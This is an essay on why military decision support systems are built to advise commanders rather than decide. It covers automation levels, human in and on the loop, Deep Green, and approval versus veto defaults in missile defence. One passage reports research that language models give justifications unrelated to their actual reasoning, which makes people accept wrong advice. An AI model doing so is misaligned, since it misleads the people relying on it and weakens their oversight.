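# Why military decision support systems are built to advise commanders rather than decide for them

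## What the principle says and what it leaves open

A military decision support system is a computer tool that gives commanders or their staff information, projections or options for a decision. The simplest ones show on a map where units are and how much fuel they have left. Others simulate a battle to estimate how a plan would turn out, and some draft the plan. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such tools back to the 1970s. The early ones used elaborate decision trees, to which engineers gradually added more expert knowledge. Developers have since moved from writing rules by hand towards training the tools on large datasets. A tool trained this way is an AI decision support system, whether it picks out tanks in drone footage or uses a large language model to write a briefing.

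Across these generations of technology, designers have mostly built tools that advise commanders and leave the decisions to them. Around 2000, Andreas Tolk and Dietmar Kunde stated this principle unusually bluntly when reporting on studies for the German Ministry of Defence, but their wording leaves more open than it first appears to.

### From mission to orders

A commander holds authority over a force and answers for what it does. The staff are the officers who collect information, draft plans and write orders for the commander. In the US Army, staffs of battalions (several hundred soldiers) and larger units follow a seven-step procedure. The staff receives a mission from the headquarters above and works out what it demands, what the enemy and the ground allow, and how much time there is. Then it develops several courses of action, each a worked-out way of carrying out the mission. A brigade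 told to cross a river might have one course of action that rushes the bridge at night and another that builds a crossing upstream. The staff analyses each one, typically by playing it through move by move against an officer who takes the enemy's part, and compares the results. The commander approves one or sends the staff back to work. Once a course of action is approved, the staff writes and distributes the orders.

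Done properly this is slow, and small headquarters often lack the people for it. That is much of the appeal of a computer aid.

In *Functional Categories of Support to Operations in Military Information Systems*, Tolk (2000) divided a similar sequence into steps and examined what software could contribute to each. Tolk was then a project manager at IABG, a German firm that did analysis for the defence ministry. A simulation can help a commander understand the situation by showing how it arose and exposing contradictions in the reports. It can also help compare courses of action by simulating each one many times with small changes; in a NATO study called Stable Defense, the German model KOSMOS simulated more than 60,000 battles. Software can also lay out the criteria relevant to a choice, though Tolk leaves it to the commander whether to use them. Once the choice is made, the chosen course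 of action already contains much of the written plan, so the staff need not repeat that work.

The step labelled "decide" differs from the earlier ones in the list because the decision, Tolk writes, "is and remains the domain of the military decision maker". Tolk then qualifies this by adding that software should take over routine work where it can, since decisions come at different levels.

Wood and colleagues place the aids at much the same points in another model of command, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The aids mainly support observing and orienting, by combining scattered intelligence into one picture. They can then support deciding by generating, evaluating and ranking options. In this account they have no part in acting.

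### Where the idea came from

The division of labour is older than the military tools. In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published the essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He had kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his supposed thinking time went on getting into a position to think, by finding, converting and plotting data. He thought computers could take over that work, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. In one of his examples, a commander using the computers of the day would have to state a problem, wait for a programmer and then queue for the machine, and the battle would be over before planning had properly begun. Licklider wanted a machine that a commander could consult while thinking.

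Licklider saw the symbiosis of people and computers as an interim arrangement, and left open how long it would last. He thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and he cited an Air Force estimate that they might do militarily significant thinking alone by 1980.

The name "decision support system" came from business. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971), by G. Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorted managers' decisions by how much structure they had. A decision is structured when somebody can write down in advance how to identify the problem, generate solutions and choose among them. A computer can make such decisions; reordering stock is the usual example. An unstructured decision has no known procedure for any of these steps, and a semi-structured decision has one for only some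 of them. Gorry and Scott Morton reserved "decision support" for tools that help with semi-structured and unstructured decisions, which nobody knew how to automate. They expected more decisions to become structured as people came to understand them well enough to write the procedure down.

### Two sentences from a German study

Tolk and Kunde wrote *Decision Support Systems – Technical Prerequisites and Military Requirements* for the Command and Control Research and Technology Symposium in Monterey, California, in June 2000. The paper drew on earlier work, including a German-language report that IABG finished in July 1999. The ministry wanted a conceptual basis for decision support systems and an estimate of how they would change command in the German Army. The systems were intended for commanders of brigades and larger formations.

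Most of the paper concerns data exchange between computer systems, but the principle comes at the start of a short chapter on operational issues. Tolk and Kunde write, "Decision support systems do not serve the incorporation of automatisms", and conclude that the systems must be interactive, meaning that a military decision-maker uses the system and receives information as support. They then add a more puzzling sentence, "Decision support systems do not form individual technical solutions."

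"Automatisms" probably translates the German *Automatismen*, which are consequences that follow by themselves once something triggers them, without anybody deciding that they should. This is an inference from the English, but it would make sense of the passage. The word cannot mean automatic calculation, because Tolk and Kunde's definition of a decision support system includes "automatic and closed models", which run from start to finish without human input. They also want software that compiles orders and courses of action automatically. On this reading, a computer may work out a plan of attack unaided, as long as completing the plan does not itself trigger the attack.

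The sentence about "individual technical solutions" has two possible readings. Because it follows the sentence on automatisms, a reader may take "solution" to mean the answer to a problem. An aid that gave the commander one finished answer would then break the principle, so aids would have to offer several options or only the material for working them out. "Solution" could also mean a product, as it does to engineers and salespeople. Tolk and Kunde would then be warning against buying a separate decision aid that shares no data with the rest of the command system and that nobody has fitted into the staff's way of working.

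The product reading is much more likely. Directly after the sentence, Tolk and Kunde say that the technical side is not the only thing to assess, and that improving the whole system of command (its process, organisation and equipment) matters more. They return to integration throughout the rest of the chapter. They want the aids available at the user's own workstation, built from modules with standard interfaces, and used in peacetime as well as in war. In his other paper of that summer, Tolk describes a piece of data-translation software as "not an isolated technical solution", and the meaning there is clear because he explains that the software belongs to a wider process of data management. The German behind "individual technical solutions" may well have been *Einzellösungen*, a common word for one-off or stand-alone systems. This is also an inference, since Tolk and Kunde do not quote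 the German.

At the time, Tolk complained that almost every defence information infrastructure consisted of separate systems, and that any links between them were improvised, took months to change and cost millions. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, published a forecast that command systems would move beyond exchanging messages and updating reports to include embedded tools for comparing courses of action. A decade later, in *Using Simulation Systems for Decision Support*, Tolk (2010) still placed stand-alone systems at the lowest level of command quality and insisted on integrating simulations into the systems that commanders already used. He also kept the other half of the principle, defining a decision support system as one that supports the decision-making of a human decision-maker.

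If the sentence is about products, the German principle does not forbid an aid from recommending a single course of action. Tolk and Kunde describe aids that compile alternatives, and they describe a commander using an aid to check a decision already made against the constraints and factors that should affect it. But an aid that recommends one course of action and then waits for the commander to decide is compatible with everything they wrote.

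### Which decisions the machine may take

Tolk and Kunde did not rule out automating decisions either. They expected decision support systems, at least in the medium term, to work mainly on "automatable decisions and simple, pre-plannable routine decisions". In their summary, the systems "relieve the military commander of simple decisions" and leave more freedom for complex ones. The paper's most memorable line, that the systems "support the military decision maker without replacing him", comes between these two passages.

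The classes come from the Code of Best Practice that NATO issued in 1999 for people who assess command and control, the arrangements by which commanders direct their forces. According to Starr and Kroening's *Lessons Recorded from Applying the NATO Code of Best Practice*, several panels had worked on the code for seven years with conventional war in mind. The code distinguishes three kinds of decision.

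A simple decision follows from facts the headquarters already has. For example, an artillery battery is low on shells, three depots hold the right type, and one of them is the nearest by an open road. Somebody has to send the trucks, but nobody needs to debate which depot to use.

An automatable decision would likewise follow from the facts once they were known. Suppose a division has prepared two plans for meeting an enemy river crossing, one for the northern bridge and one for the southern. Its staff worked out both plans weeks ago and now needs only to learn which bridge the enemy will use. Tolk expected a good deal from prepared plans like these, particularly in peacekeeping. He describes them as templates. Software finds the ones that fit the situation, fills in the details and presents them to the commander.

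A complex decision needs judgement even when the information is good. For example, a commander may have to decide whether to commit the division's only reserve tonight or hold it back in case the attack in the north is a feint. That decision depends on what the commander thinks the enemy intends and how much risk the mission is worth, so two competent commanders with the same information could choose differently.

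Given these classes, "without replacing him" protects the commander's place in the organisation and the decisions that need judgement, but not obviously every decision that now comes to him. Gorry and Scott Morton left structured decisions to ordinary automation and used the term "decision support" for the rest. Tolk and Kunde's German paper broadens the term by having decision support systems start with the structured decisions.

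The automatable class is also less safe than its name suggests, because a choice that follows from the facts is only as good as those facts. Tolk and Kunde describe what a headquarters knows of a battle as "vague, uncertain, incomplete, and contradictory". A simulation needs precise, complete data to start from, so a person or a program has to convert the information every time more arrives. If the enemy stages a show of force at the northern bridge as a deception, the condition for the northern plan appears to be met and the division marches the wrong way. An experienced officer might have recognized the deception. The decision was complex all along, but it looked automatable because the staff had prepared for it. The paper gives no rule for who sorts decisions into the classes, or for what should happen when a decision changes class halfway through.

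### How much automation

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was working on remote-controlled undersea vehicles when he and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation in 1978. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000, and most later discussion uses some form of the 2000 version. The right-hand column below is an addition to the scale.

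| Level | What the computer does | If the person does not respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts |
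| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | The computer acts |

The scale describes one task at a time, so a single headquarters can use several levels at once. A warship's crew may want a higher level of automation for defending against incoming missiles than for planning tomorrow's patrol. The 2000 restatement also separated four kinds of work that a machine can do: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can have its own level. A system might collect and sort radar tracks without human help, yet play no part in choosing targets.

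The debate now centers on the boundary between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, a human is in the loop, meaning that nothing happens until a person approves it. At level 6, a human is on the loop, meaning that the machine acts unless a person stops it. Level 7 also counts as on the loop, but only if the machine reports its action early enough for someone to halt or reverse it. Higher levels give a supervisor less and less information to act on.

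Whether a person is *in* or *on* the loop depends on their causal role in the decision, not on how much attention they pay. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a person as on the loop when the process, run normally, always produces a decision without them, but they could intervene to prevent, change or override the result. If the result needs the person's endorsement before it takes effect, they are in the loop, however routine the endorsement has become. A watch officer who studies every track on the screen with a finger over the stop button is therefore on the loop, while a colleague who signs each proposal without reading it is in the loop.

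For complex decisions, the German principle belongs somewhere between levels 2 and 5 on the scale, and the text does not narrow it further. Tolk and Kunde do not settle where it belongs for simple decisions. A commander who must still approve each truckload of shells gains little relief, which suggests level 6 or above. But a machine that acts when a timer runs out is an automatism, if the German word has its usual sense. Tolk and Kunde could reasonably answer that the commander made the real decision earlier, by telling the system how to handle resupply. That answer would greatly widen what the principle allows, because a commander can issue standing instructions about many things besides shells.

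*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) openly proposes human command with AI-supported control. Command means setting the mission's purpose and the limits within which others may act, and control means carrying out the mission on the spot. In the paper's worked example, a soldier lies wounded, and the commander states the intent, sets the limits and delegates the rescue to a machine. This puts the machine at risk instead of the other team members, who carry on with their own tasks. The commander keeps final authority over the mission throughout, but the machine makes choices during the rescue that a sergeant would once have made.

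People outside the armed forces who build AI into systems that must be trustworthy also expect to give those systems more autonomy. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treated a human in the loop as today's default, and many anticipated a move to a human on the loop. One, discussing the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and remove them gradually as confidence in the system grew. The exception was a defence surveillance project, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions and so rules out the move, however good the technology becomes.

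Pressure for speed has the same effect. Tolk and Kunde hoped that decision support would make decisions both faster and better. When NATO revised its code in 2002, it warned analysts that command work often involves a trade-off between time and quality, so a figure for speed means little without a minimum standard of accuracy. Human approval at level 5 takes time, and a headquarters in a hurry can save that time either by moving up to level 6 or by approving faster. The scale doesn't distinguish a two-second approval from one that follows an hour's argument, since both are level 5.

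Tolk and Kunde wanted users of a decision support system to understand its assumptions, its limits and the mathematical methods inside it. They thought this would take continuous training for both commanders and staffs, and Tolk called training in the use of such tools the most crucial element in their success. This was a lot to ask of a brigade staff even in 2000, when the methods were optimisation routines and combat simulations that an analyst could explain line by line.

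## The case for informing the commander and leaving the decision alone

Some supporters of the principle would keep decision aids at the lowest levels of the automation scale. They want an aid to show commanders what is happening and what their plans could lead to, without recommending a decision for them to approve. Much of the argument came from engineers and psychologists who worked on decision aids and thought that those that recommend decisions failed in ways better programming would not fix.

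### Situations the designer did not foresee

A system that prescribes answers depends on assumptions its designers made beforehand. In the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, these were mostly rules that engineers wrote after questioning specialists. Such rules work as long as the engineers anticipated the factors that matter in a situation. They may not have anticipated, for example, an enemy mounting missiles on fishing boats, or a truce that collapses in one village and holds in the next. A program with no rule for such a case may apply the closest rule it has, and its output will look the same as when the rule fits.

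Engineers call this tendency brittleness. In *Results of an Investigation of Concepts for Developing Computer-Based Decision Support*, Chalmers (1998) reported that aids that prescribe answers are often criticized for it. Chalmers worked at a Canadian defence laboratory that was exploring a decision aid for the navy's Halifax-class frigates. He expected crews to face situations that neither the designers nor written doctrine had covered, so the aid had to help them follow recommended procedures while leaving them free to improvise.

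This assumes that people cope with novelty better than machines do. Chalmers repeated the usual view of the time, that people were better at common-sense reasoning and at acting in new situations, while machines were better at deduction and at watching for rare events that somebody had specified in advance. That comparison was fair when machines ran on hand-written rules. But this assumption is the part of the case that technical progress is most likely to weaken, because a model trained on a vast range of text leaves far fewer situations uncovered than a few hundred rules do.

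### From radar echo to "hostile"

The argument from poor data depends less on how capable the machine is. Tolk and Kunde described battlefield information as vague and contradictory, and Chalmers gives an example from a frigate's operations room. The crew classify every radar contact as pending, unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect or hostile, and the classification can change as evidence arrives.

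Suppose an aircraft leaves a busy coast and heads towards the ship. It does not answer the automatic request to identify itself, so it could be an enemy or a civilian aircraft with broken equipment. The ship's receivers pick up a radar signal from roughly the same direction, but both patrol and strike aircraft carry that type of radar. Another ship has reported a hostile aircraft in the area, but the report is a minute old and may concern a different one.

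An officer can keep all of this in mind as "probably military, possibly armed, perhaps not the one they reported", but a program that ranks threats and assigns weapons needs definite inputs. A person or a piece of software has to decide whether the report and the echo belong to the same aircraft, which type of aircraft is sending the signal, whether silence counts as a hostile sign, and whether the heading means an attack. The result is a symbol on the screen marked "hostile" with a priority number beside it, and it looks the same whether or not those choices were right. If each of the four is right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, all four are right only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

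Everyday words cause the same trouble. Researchers at Britain's DRA Centre for Human Sciences, who studied aircrews working with "intelligent" automation, pointed out that the crews may base many of their judgements on concepts as vague as high, low, near or far. A simple program has to set an exact cutoff for each one. If "near" ends at 20 miles, the program won't count a contact at 21 miles as near.

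One remedy is to have the program report how sure it is, but users can misread the numbers. In the 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods warned that the expert systems of the day typically calculated confidence values that could only rank the possibilities, but often displayed them as if the gaps between the numbers were meaningful. A user who saw 0.8 beside one diagnosis and 0.4 beside another would naturally think the first was twice as likely. Sounder statistical methods avoid this mistake, but they still need a starting estimate of how often aircraft on this coast turn out to be hostile, and nobody has a good one on the first day of a war.

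People also have to convert the data. On the Canadian frigates of the 1990s, operators combined the reports by hand. But officers who have made the conversion themselves know where it is weak and can do something about it. Chalmers lists some options: sending a helicopter for a closer look, changing course to watch how the contact responds, or asking another ship. Each takes time, and a missile may already be on its way. An aid that points out conflicting reports helps officers choose among these options more than one that has already resolved the conflict.

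Bad data can also come from a commander's own side. CEPA's *AI Would Have Failed to Protect Mosul* partly blames exaggerated reports about the Iraqi city's defenders for its fall to Islamic State. A program would have calculated correctly from the precise but exaggerated figures it was given, and the city would still have fallen.

### An enemy who studies the system

The enemy produces much of the information in a battle and has good reason to falsify it, which is easier when the defender follows a fixed rule. If a ship's software treats any aircraft as neutral when it stays in a civil air corridor and answers the identification query, an attacker who learns this can pass as neutral by doing both. The trick will work against every ship with the same software, whereas captains differ in how they judge an approaching aircraft.

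An officer can ask why the enemy is letting something be seen, which can't be determined from the data alone. Commanders still fall for deceptions, and some of the most famous in military history fooled experienced generals. Developers could write software to check for deception and update it as the enemy changes tactics, but they would need examples of each new trick, which a competent enemy won't reveal until it matters.

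### Changing a plan someone else made

Even a good plan soon needs changing. In *Simulation-Based Decision Support for Military Planning*, Seehuus, Rise and colleagues (2019) quote the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who held that no operation extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. They add that planners and commanders can adapt at that point because of what they learned while making the plan. A staff that has debated whether to take the northern or the southern road knows why it chose the southern one, and can tell when one of those reasons no longer holds.

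Seehuus and colleagues treat this as already accepted, and it shaped the planning aid they built at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Their software suggests routes, which users can override by adding points that the route must pass through. It also marks places with a view of a target, but it accounts only for the height of the ground, so users have to allow for trees themselves. They say one purpose of simulating a plan is to understand what it depends on and so prepare for its failure.

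Woods found a civilian version of the problem in chip design. An engineer could have a program wire a circuit, but the program placed all but five of the wires and left the engineer to finish the job. The engineer did not know why the program had put everything else where it did, so the only way to connect the remaining wires was to think through the entire circuit from the beginning.

### Prosthesis or tool

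David Woods wrote the article while working at the research centre of Westinghouse, the American engineering company. In it he mainly criticises an imaginary computer consultant modelled on the expert systems of the time. The machine prompts the user for the data it needs and produces a solution. The user may request an explanation, then accepts or overrides the solution. The designers have concentrated on making the solutions usually correct, and have left the user to supply data and catch mistakes.

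Woods doubted that people could do the second job, telling a machine's good solutions from its bad ones. Researchers knew very little about how well users do this, and users who stop solving problems themselves may lose the skill they would need for it. He also described a double bind in which the user remains responsible for the outcome but in practice can only accept or reject the machine's solution. Some users will therefore find reasons to reject every solution, while others will stop overriding the machine because the consequences of wrongly going against its advice are too serious.

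Woods wanted the consultant to work "more as a staff member", with the human in charge. Part of his evidence came from studies of people who advised computer users at universities. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for some facts and then announced a solution, often to a narrower problem than the one the user had. In the better sessions, the two worked out together what the problem was. These studies are weak evidence for how to design a warship, but they gave Woods a list of questions that a good aid should answer: what happens if I do this, what has to be true first, and what are the side effects?

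Chalmers later described the two kinds of aid as prosthesis and tool. A prosthesis supplies the "correct" answer, and so replaces the operator or makes up for weaknesses in human reasoning. A tool is designed for a competent user who is short of time, memory or attention, and strengthens what that user is already doing. Examples of tools are an alarm that draws attention to a change in a contact's behaviour and a program that takes over tedious scheduling calculations.

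Woods and Chalmers both allowed exceptions. Woods accepted automated decisions where the problem was a dangerous environment. Chalmers thought a frigate needed both kinds of aid, and that a prosthesis was appropriate when events had overwhelmed the crew. But he thought designers and operators had to understand how the aid's own performance would degrade in the same circumstances, or it would be a case of "the blind leading the blind". The crew also had to stay involved enough to take over again afterwards.

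### Deep Green

The most ambitious attempt to build a tool of this kind for army commanders was probably Deep Green, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The agency asked industry for proposals on 16 July 2007, according to Washington Technology's *DARPA seeks industry ideas for 'Deep Green'* (2007). The programme's manager, the army officer John Surdu, had served in a brigade headquarters where events often overturned plans before anyone could carry them out. Deep Green was meant to make surprises rare, and in AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, Surdu defines a surprise as a point in a battle where the commander has no options left.

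A commander would sketch a plan on a screen and talk through it, much as on paper. A module called Commander's Associate would turn the sketch and speech into a detailed course of action for a brigade. The staff would add other options, including some for the enemy. A second module, Blitzkrieg, would then project how the options might unfold against each other. Most combat models of the time calculated losses and gave a statistical spread of results, but Blitzkrieg was supposed to produce different kinds of outcome. When two forces met, one might collapse quickly, one might break off and leave the other to choose whether to pursue, or both might suffer heavily and withdraw.

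All these futures went into a branching diagram. The third module, Crystal Ball, would continually compare the diagram with reports from the battle and revise the likelihood of each branch. According to the solicitation, which Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid* quotes at length, Crystal Ball would also score each future for its value and the flexibility it left. It would drop futures that had become very improbable, prompt the commander for new options where a likely future lacked them, and signal when a decision was approaching.

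Blitzkrieg mostly informs the commander. It helps answer Woods's question about what happens next, using plans that people made. Commander's Associate goes further, because it fills in details that the commander did not draw. Crystal Ball steers the commander by influencing which futures they consider and when, even though the commander still makes every choice.

A design that the contractor SAIC described in 2008 shows how strong that influence could be. In *A Multi Threaded and Resolution Approach to Simulated Futures Evaluation*, Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues gave most of the computing power to the most likely futures. In the near term, a future with a probability above 50 per cent would get a simulation of individual tanks and soldiers, one between 25 and 50 per cent a coarser model of whole units, and one below 25 per cent a model that they compared to the board game Risk. Below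 some minimum, the system would not simulate a future at all. They called the percentages notional and acknowledged that unlikely futures with severe consequences still need attention. But the probabilities come partly from the simulations, so a future that looks unlikely at first, as an enemy's planned surprise usually will, gets the crudest test of whether it really is.

Pratt and colleagues insist that Deep Green will not replace the commander or the staff. They also write that it relies on people to "interpret, understand, and execute the recommended plans", a list that does not include choosing a plan. DARPA was also moving toward a larger role for the machine. Its solicitation acknowledged that leaders in the field "generally do not want machine-generated courses of action", but it announced modest efforts to generate some, at first by varying the options that people had drawn.

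DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) gives the cost of Deep Green as $10.9 million in fiscal year 2009, with $19.3 million planned for 2010 and $17.7 million for 2011. By then the agency had sketching and speech tools, fast models for generating possible futures, and software for evaluating them. It planned to combine these into a first prototype in 2010, then test the technology in exercises against a live enemy and complete its transfer to the army in 2011. The agency promised that Deep Green would reduce the number of staff officers in an operations centre. That is hard to reconcile with the argument about making one's own plans, since those officers would have made them.

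It is not clear from the programme's published documents how well the prototype performed or when DARPA stopped work. A late record of the programme, Shephard Media's *DARPA draws upon Adapx for C2 solution*, reports a $1.8 million contract for the firm Adapx to fit its speech and sketch system into the army's existing command software. The part that took input from the commander was therefore moving into service, but it is hard to say whether the rest failed or ran out of sponsors.

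### The argument in 2025

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) restates much of this case as it applies to aids that learn from data. They wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and its intended readers are commanders who have to judge whether to rely on such an aid.

Brittle systems can fail when used outside their intended scope. A model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may not find them in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different, and its users may not notice that it is performing worse. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the physics is well understood, but it has no comparable laws for predicting an uprising. Probasco and colleagues are especially wary of the all-purpose "battle buddy", a chatbot that identifies enemy units, drafts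 courses of action and sends commands to drones, because users can't tell from a friendly conversation which of these jobs anyone has tested.

They add scarcity to the older complaints about data. Social media posts are plentiful, but the uprisings an analyst might want to predict from them number in the hundreds at most. Language models can also produce justifications for a recommendation that match what the user expects but have little to do with how the model reached it, and research has found that such explanations make people more willing to accept wrong advice. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, makes a similar distinction. Asking whether an AI system is reliable works reasonably well when it classifies objects or summarises reports, but less well when it generates plans or predicts the enemy's behaviour. As Woods had argued, the human and the machine should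 be judged together.

Some uncertainty also remains however much data a commander has. After enough tosses of a fair coin, you can be very sure that it lands heads half the time, but you still don't know how the next toss will land. Probasco and colleagues think that predicting an enemy's next move is like predicting an opponent's in rock, paper, scissors. They reject a Russian statement that AI could eliminate uncertainty in assessing a situation, and conclude that humans must still exercise judgement.

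The coin example shows that a confident single forecast is a mistake whoever makes it, and that the commander is really choosing which risks to run. It gives no reason to prefer a human guess to a machine's, because a commander can't predict the coin either. The conclusion that a human should decide also requires the premise that accepting risks with other people's lives belongs to the person in command. Many officers would agree with that premise, but it is a claim about authority, so the coin example is irrelevant to it.

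A less prominent point in the same report may support the case better. Few combat models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated, but armed forces still use them because they help structure decisions and challenge commanders' assumptions. The best practical reason for having an aid inform the commander rather than decide is that a model can help a commander find good questions even when nobody should trust its answers.

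Probasco and colleagues do not insist on that line. They see nothing inherently wrong with using language models for decision support, but they recommend that commanders decide when, where and in what context each system is used, train and qualify its operators, and record its failures. Their example of good practice is the US Navy's close-in gun system, which can fire by itself but does so only under strict conditions.

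### Choosing what to show

Critics can object that an aid which "only informs" still influences the decision. Someone chose what appears on the screen, in what order and in which colour, and a commander can't pick an option he or she never sees. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, recalls the "body count" of Robert McNamara's Pentagon during the Vietnam War as a warning against relying too much on numbers. Although the count was only information and came with no recommendation, it strongly influenced what commanders regarded as success.

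The objection is largely right, and Woods had already partly conceded it. One of the aids he favoured was a graphic display, which he called a "conceptual looking glass", through which the user views the problem. Someone has to design that display and choose what it shows. Human staffs filter information too. An intelligence officer who briefs for ten minutes leaves out nearly everything that came in overnight. Commanders have always decided from filtered information, so the principle cannot sensibly require otherwise.

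Supporters can still defend a difference in what the commander can do about the filter. A commander can question a staff officer, ask for the discarded reports, or send someone to look. A good tool would allow the same. Pratt and colleagues provided for some of this in Deep Green, whose software was to mark the diagram wherever it stopped exploring a future and explain why. But DARPA wanted to cut the time for generating and analysing a set of options from 30 minutes to three, and a headquarters working that fast is unlikely to spend long reading about the futures its software has dropped.

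## The case for dividing decisions between commander and machine

A warship under missile attack may have less than a minute to respond. Woods and Chalmers, who wanted decision aids to work as tools, both made exceptions for emergencies like that. A middle view extends this reasoning to all decisions, so that how much to hand over depends on what the decision is, the time available, and whether the people who would otherwise make it can still cope. Each task in a headquarters would then have its own boundary between commander and machine, and some of those boundaries should move over the course of a day.

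### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a way to divide work between people and machines by splitting a task into four stages that a machine can perform. On a frigate, gathering information means picking up radar echoes and following them. Analysis means projecting each contact's course and flagging the ones heading for the ship. Choosing means pairing a threat with a weapon, and acting means launching the weapon. A designer could automate the tracking and projecting almost completely, have the software suggest a weapon, and leave the firing key to an officer.

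The designer chooses a provisional level of automation for each stage, then considers how it would affect the people using it. They might have less work, but they might also stop checking the machine, lose the skill to manage without it, or lose situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. The designer then weighs how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be.

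Automating the choice of action therefore calls for particular caution where errors have serious consequences. If software misjudges a contact during analysis, an officer choosing a weapon may still notice the mistake. If the software also chooses and fires the weapon, the missile is launched without that check.

Researchers disagree about how well the model describes real operators. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another critic, Kaber, that models based on stages of human information processing may not capture what people do in complex systems, and they want research to move away from constrained, artificial tasks. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others would address some of Kaber's concerns. The middle view can hold despite this dispute, because it depends only on the claim that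 a ship can sensibly automate tracking more than firing.

### A missile comes over the horizon

A 2002 paper from FGAN, a German defence research establishment, used the ten levels of automation to limit how much a machine may do on its own. It put normal support at levels 2 to 6, which range from a machine that lists options to one that acts unless somebody vetoes it in time. It accepted level 7, where the machine acts and then reports, only for last-chance defence against threats such as an incoming missile. It ruled out levels 8 to 10, where the crew may never learn what the machine did.

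These limits are looser than Tolk and Kunde's wording of two years earlier, because FGAN treated level 6 as normal, and level 6 is probably an "automatism" in their sense.

Some arithmetic shows why anyone would want level 7. A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is fairly close. The distance at which it appears, in kilometres, is roughly

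d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, d is about 27.6 kilometres. A subsonic missile covers perhaps 300 metres a second and a fast supersonic one 700.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar and computer need 5 seconds to establish a track, and the ship's interceptor flies at 700 metres a second and must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. Suppose the ship also needs 3 seconds to see whether one shot has missed before it fires another.

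| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 700 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from appearing to hitting the ship | 92 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Time to decide, if the ship fires only once | 63 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Time to decide, if the ship allows for a second shot | 49 seconds | None |

In twenty seconds an officer can hear a report, look at the screen and say yes, but there is no time to send a helicopter for a closer look. To get a second chance at the faster missile, the ship has to fire as soon as it has a track.

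A veto, as at level 6, doesn't solve this, because waiting ten seconds for an objection takes as long as waiting ten seconds for approval. The second shot is lost either way. The system can take that shot only if it fires first and reports afterwards.

The crew gains time if a helicopter or another ship spots the missile earlier, and is worse off if several missiles arrive together. But a captain can make much of the decision before any missile appears, by choosing whether the ship should fire automatically at anything that flies like one.

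### Approving and vetoing

Chalmers set out five modes in which a frigate's crew could hand over authority to the machine, similar to the modes the Canadian ships already had for evaluating threats and assigning weapons.

| Mode | What the system does | Who has authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent or manual | Nothing | The operator |
| Informative | Supplies information, some of it on request | The operator |
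| Cooperative | Works on the decision with the operator | Divided by type of decision, or shared, with one side able to override the other |
| Automatic | Decides and acts, but answers questions and lets the operator influence how it works | The system |
| Independent | Decides and acts without consulting anyone | The system |

The operator picks a mode, which stays active until the operator picks another. People who want aids only to inform would allow nothing beyond informative mode. FGAN's limits would rule out independent mode, in which the system is a black box that doesn't need a screen.

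Cooperative mode covers many arrangements, and Chalmers even allowed for versions in which the system can override the operator. If the operator keeps the final say over firing, there are two possible protocols. The system can act only if the operator first agrees (level 5 on the ten-level scale), or it can act unless the operator vetoes (level 6).

An operator may do nothing because of overload, a broken headset or doubt. The ship's weapons then stay silent if they need the operator's approval to fire, but they fire if the operator only has the power to veto.

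Which default is better depends on how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be. Let p be the probability that the contact is a missile, M the harm from failing to fire at a missile, and F the harm from firing at something innocent. Shooting by default does less expected harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If firing at an innocent aircraft and failing to fire at a hostile one are equally bad, firing is justified only when p, the probability that the aircraft is hostile, is above 50 per cent. If firing at an innocent aircraft is nine times as bad, p has to be above 90 per cent. Sensors can't measure that ratio because it is a judgement about whose lives to risk, so even the choice of default is partly a command decision.

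In mid-ocean during a war, almost anything flying low and fast towards the ship is a missile, so giving the captain only a veto looks reasonable. Near a coast there are also airliners and fishing boats, and a captain would rather approve each shot. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in such waters in 1988. Chalmers also points out that coastal waters shorten reaction times, because shore defences can strike with little warning and echoes from the land degrade the ship's sensors. The crew therefore has less time to check each target there, even though the civilian traffic makes checking more necessary.

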